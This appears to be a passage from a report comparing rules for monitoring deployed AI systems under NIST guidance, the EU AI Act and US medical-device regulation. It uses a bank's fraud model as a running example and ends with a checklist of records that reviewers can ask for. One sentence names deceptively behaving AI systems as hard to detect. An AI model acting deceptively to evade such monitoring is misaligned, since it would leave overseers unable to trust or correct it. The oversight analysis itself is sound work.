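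Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column shows where the properties of the bank's payment screen would most naturally fall.

| Category | Question | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Accuracy and drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Broken data feeds and server faults |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to people? | Whether staff can interpret the flags |
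| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | Attack success rate |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and standards? | Legal duties on any of these properties |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people more widely? | Unequal harm to groups |

None of Rao and colleagues' six categories is devoted to privacy. They treat privacy mainly as an obstacle to monitoring, because the logs that explain a failure may contain personal data. Membership inference would presumably fall under security, but the only barrier they list specifically for that category is the difficulty of detecting AI systems that behave deceptively. A company that based its monitoring plan on the six categories could easily leave out privacy tests.

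Fairness is listed under large-scale impacts, where a workshop participant asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others. The bank could also treat a gap in false-positive rates between groups as a fault in how the system functions. If it assigns each category to a different team, it also needs someone to check whether one team's fix has weakened a property that another team is responsible for.

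The document lists difficulties in monitoring drift, including late and missing labels, but recommends no test for it. Participants wanted baselines, as well as thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked how linking monitoring more closely to intervention affects drift monitoring. This is a problem for the bank because each retraining changes the model whose decline it is trying to track.

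The document also leaves open who should monitor, who should fix what monitoring finds, and how often to check. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also asked whether the schedule should depend on time, events or both.

### Lifetime duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its monitoring duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The bank's payment screen would therefore probably not be high-risk, but a model the bank built to score loan applicants would be.

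The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use, which gives a reviewer a figure to compare with current performance. The article doesn't require the provider to declare an attack success rate.

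The security duty requires the provider, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to corrupted training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, which presumably include membership inference. The article doesn't mention distribution shift by name, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness in machine learning often includes handling such shifts, for instance when a new X-ray machine changes how images look.

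Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This happens, for example, when software that directs police patrols learns from the crimes those patrols discover. The article doesn't specify whether the rule applies to a model that its developer retrains every ten weeks, although the feedback loop works in much the same way.

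The Act otherwise addresses fairness mainly through its rules on data, which require providers to look for harmful biases and correct them. The rules do not set a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. Article 4a, added by a 2026 amendment, helps providers check for bias by restating and widening an exceptional permission to use sensitive data such as ethnicity. Providers may use this data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the data, so an outside auditor may have to ask the provider to run the fairness test.

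The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The effort must be proportionate to the risks. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. Banks can build the plan for a credit model into their existing internal controls, so a reviewer may not find a separate document.

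### Dates and incident reports

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them, including Article 15, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

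The postponement doesn't cover Article 72 or the duty to report incidents in Article 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. On a plain reading of the amended Act, however, they bind very few providers so far, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the requirements that a provider would monitor against are postponed. The Act also exempts systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

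This exemption could reward companies for leaving outdated models in place. A lender that released a credit model in 2027 could stay outside the monitoring duty for years if it never redesigned the model, but would have to comply once it did. The amendment doesn't settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

Once the duty applies, a provider must report serious incidents to a national authority, or in some cases to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical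 devices already covered by the EU's device laws, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

A slow decline in accuracy doesn't trigger a report by itself. Unlawful discrimination could, but someone has to measure it first. When the payment screen's false-positive rate doubled in group B, no single customer could have seen the pattern. Rao and colleagues cite the same concern about incident databases, which may miss a harm that affects thousands of people slightly.

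The provider must investigate each serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system during that investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A company that needs to roll back quickly should therefore first save the faulty version, its settings and its logs.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Medical device makers in the United States often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly change a device, which would make regular retraining very slow. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises specified future changes when it first assesses the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the maker can then make those changes without a new marketing application. The FDA issued its final guidance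 on these plans in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025.

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that the FDA recommends three parts for such a plan. The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model twice a year on images from listed machines. It could release a new version only if that version found at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a protected test set and recall fell by no more than 2 points in any age group. A version that found 91% overall but lost 4 points of recall among patients over 80 would fail. Extending the software to children would be outside the plan and could require a new application.

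This arrangement guards well against choosing a test after seeing the results. But it governs changes to the model, and a model can also fail because its patients change, as may have happened with the sepsis alerts during the pandemic. A device whose software never changes may have no such plan. The guidance is also not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

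On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in the real world and to detect and respond to changes, as Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports. The request does not create a duty to monitor. The agency acknowledged that drift can make a device less accurate or more biased. It also said that current evaluation methods are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions, according to Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its questions covered metrics, timeframes, data sources and the use of human reviewers, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

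Older US rules, which apply to medical devices in general, require manufacturers to report harm. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The manufacturer can comply without calculating an error rate.

### Comparing the three

| | NIST AI 800-4 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US medical-device rules |
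|---|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor | Nobody; the document leaves the question open | The provider, which may use deployers' data | The manufacturer, for reports of harm and for tests in its change plan |
| What to measure | Six categories, with no required metrics | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements; the provider chooses most metrics | The tests in the change plan; no general accuracy measure for use |
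| How often | Open question | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no set interval | Before each planned change, with no general interval in between |
| What triggers a report | Nothing | A serious incident | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction |
| What outsiders can see | No results to publish | Authorities can obtain records; the public has no general right to monitoring results | The FDA publishes many reports of harm, but not routine monitoring results |

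Under the EU AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documents about an AI system through the national authority that supervises it. Article 72 does not give a rejected loan applicant who suspects that a model has become unfair a similar right to see its error rates.

None of the three sets a budget for test attacks, a limit on privacy loss or a maximum fairness gap. These omissions are partly reasonable, since a limit that suits a fraud model could be useless for a medical scanner. But they also mean two providers can follow the same rule and offer very different protection.

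Article 72 of the EU AI Act sets no interval for monitoring checks, and the interval can matter a lot. Suppose a bank's fraud-detection model begins to miss 30 extra frauds a week, starting at a random time. With yearly checks, the decline would last 26 weeks on average before anyone looked, and 780 extra frauds would get through. With monthly checks, the average would be about 65. If the model were a high-risk system, Article 72 would not clearly rule out yearly checks. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, but the template will be voluntary.

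### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

Because the rules are so open-ended, a written plan is weak evidence of a working monitor. The reviewer should ask for records that would be hard to produce without one.

| Ask for | What it should contain | Sign of monitoring only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline record | A date before release and enough detail to repeat the tests | Nobody can reproduce the original results |
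| All results since release | Counts as well as rates, for each model version | Only summary charts, or gaps in bad months |
| Alarm log | When each alarm went off, who investigated, what they found and what they did | No alarms, or alarms closed without a cause |
| History of alarm limits | The reason for each limit and the date someone set it | A limit that rose just after an alarm |
| Attack tests | The attacks, their dates, the attacker's budget and proof that they work on an undefended copy | The same old attacks every year |
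| Privacy records | A ledger entry for every training run, and recent membership and extraction tests | More model versions than ledger entries |
| Fairness results | Group sizes, error rates and margins of error | One verdict of "fair" for all groups |
| Tests after repairs | Robustness, privacy and fairness results for the version now in use | Results from an earlier version |

The reviewer should compare records that different people keep. If the engineers' release log lists 12 versions of the model but the privacy ledger has 9 entries, three versions may have been released without anyone adding up the privacy loss. The bank's complaint files are also worth checking. If customers reported a problem in March and the monitoring records show nothing unusual until June, someone should be able to explain the delay.

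A monitoring log with no alarms is suspicious. Suppose the bank plans to run 20 independent tests a week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing goes wrong, it should expect about ten false alarms a year, and the chance of having none is only about 1 in 35,000. If a year's log is empty, probably either the tests did not run as planned or nobody recorded the alarms.

Participants in the NIST workshops also warned that organisations tend to measure whatever is easiest, and that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve the number. A bank might have excellent records of how quickly its model responds but almost none of the frauds it misses. The reviewer should start from the ways the system could harm people and ask which record would reveal each one. They can also ask for an example of a decision that monitoring changed, such as a delayed release or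 a restricted service. A bank that has run a model for three years without such a change may have been lucky, but its staff should still be able to say which result would make them switch the model off and who has the authority to do it.

The most convincing evidence that monitoring works is a drill. The reviewer chooses a fault without warning the monitoring team, and an engineer introduces it into a copy of the live system that has the same alarms. The fault could be a blank country field, or a batch of old frauds that the model is known to miss, with their labels arriving after the usual delay. The reviewer then measures how long it takes for someone to notice the problem, identify the cause and choose a response. The bank fails the drill if the detector works but the alarm goes to a former employee's mailbox.
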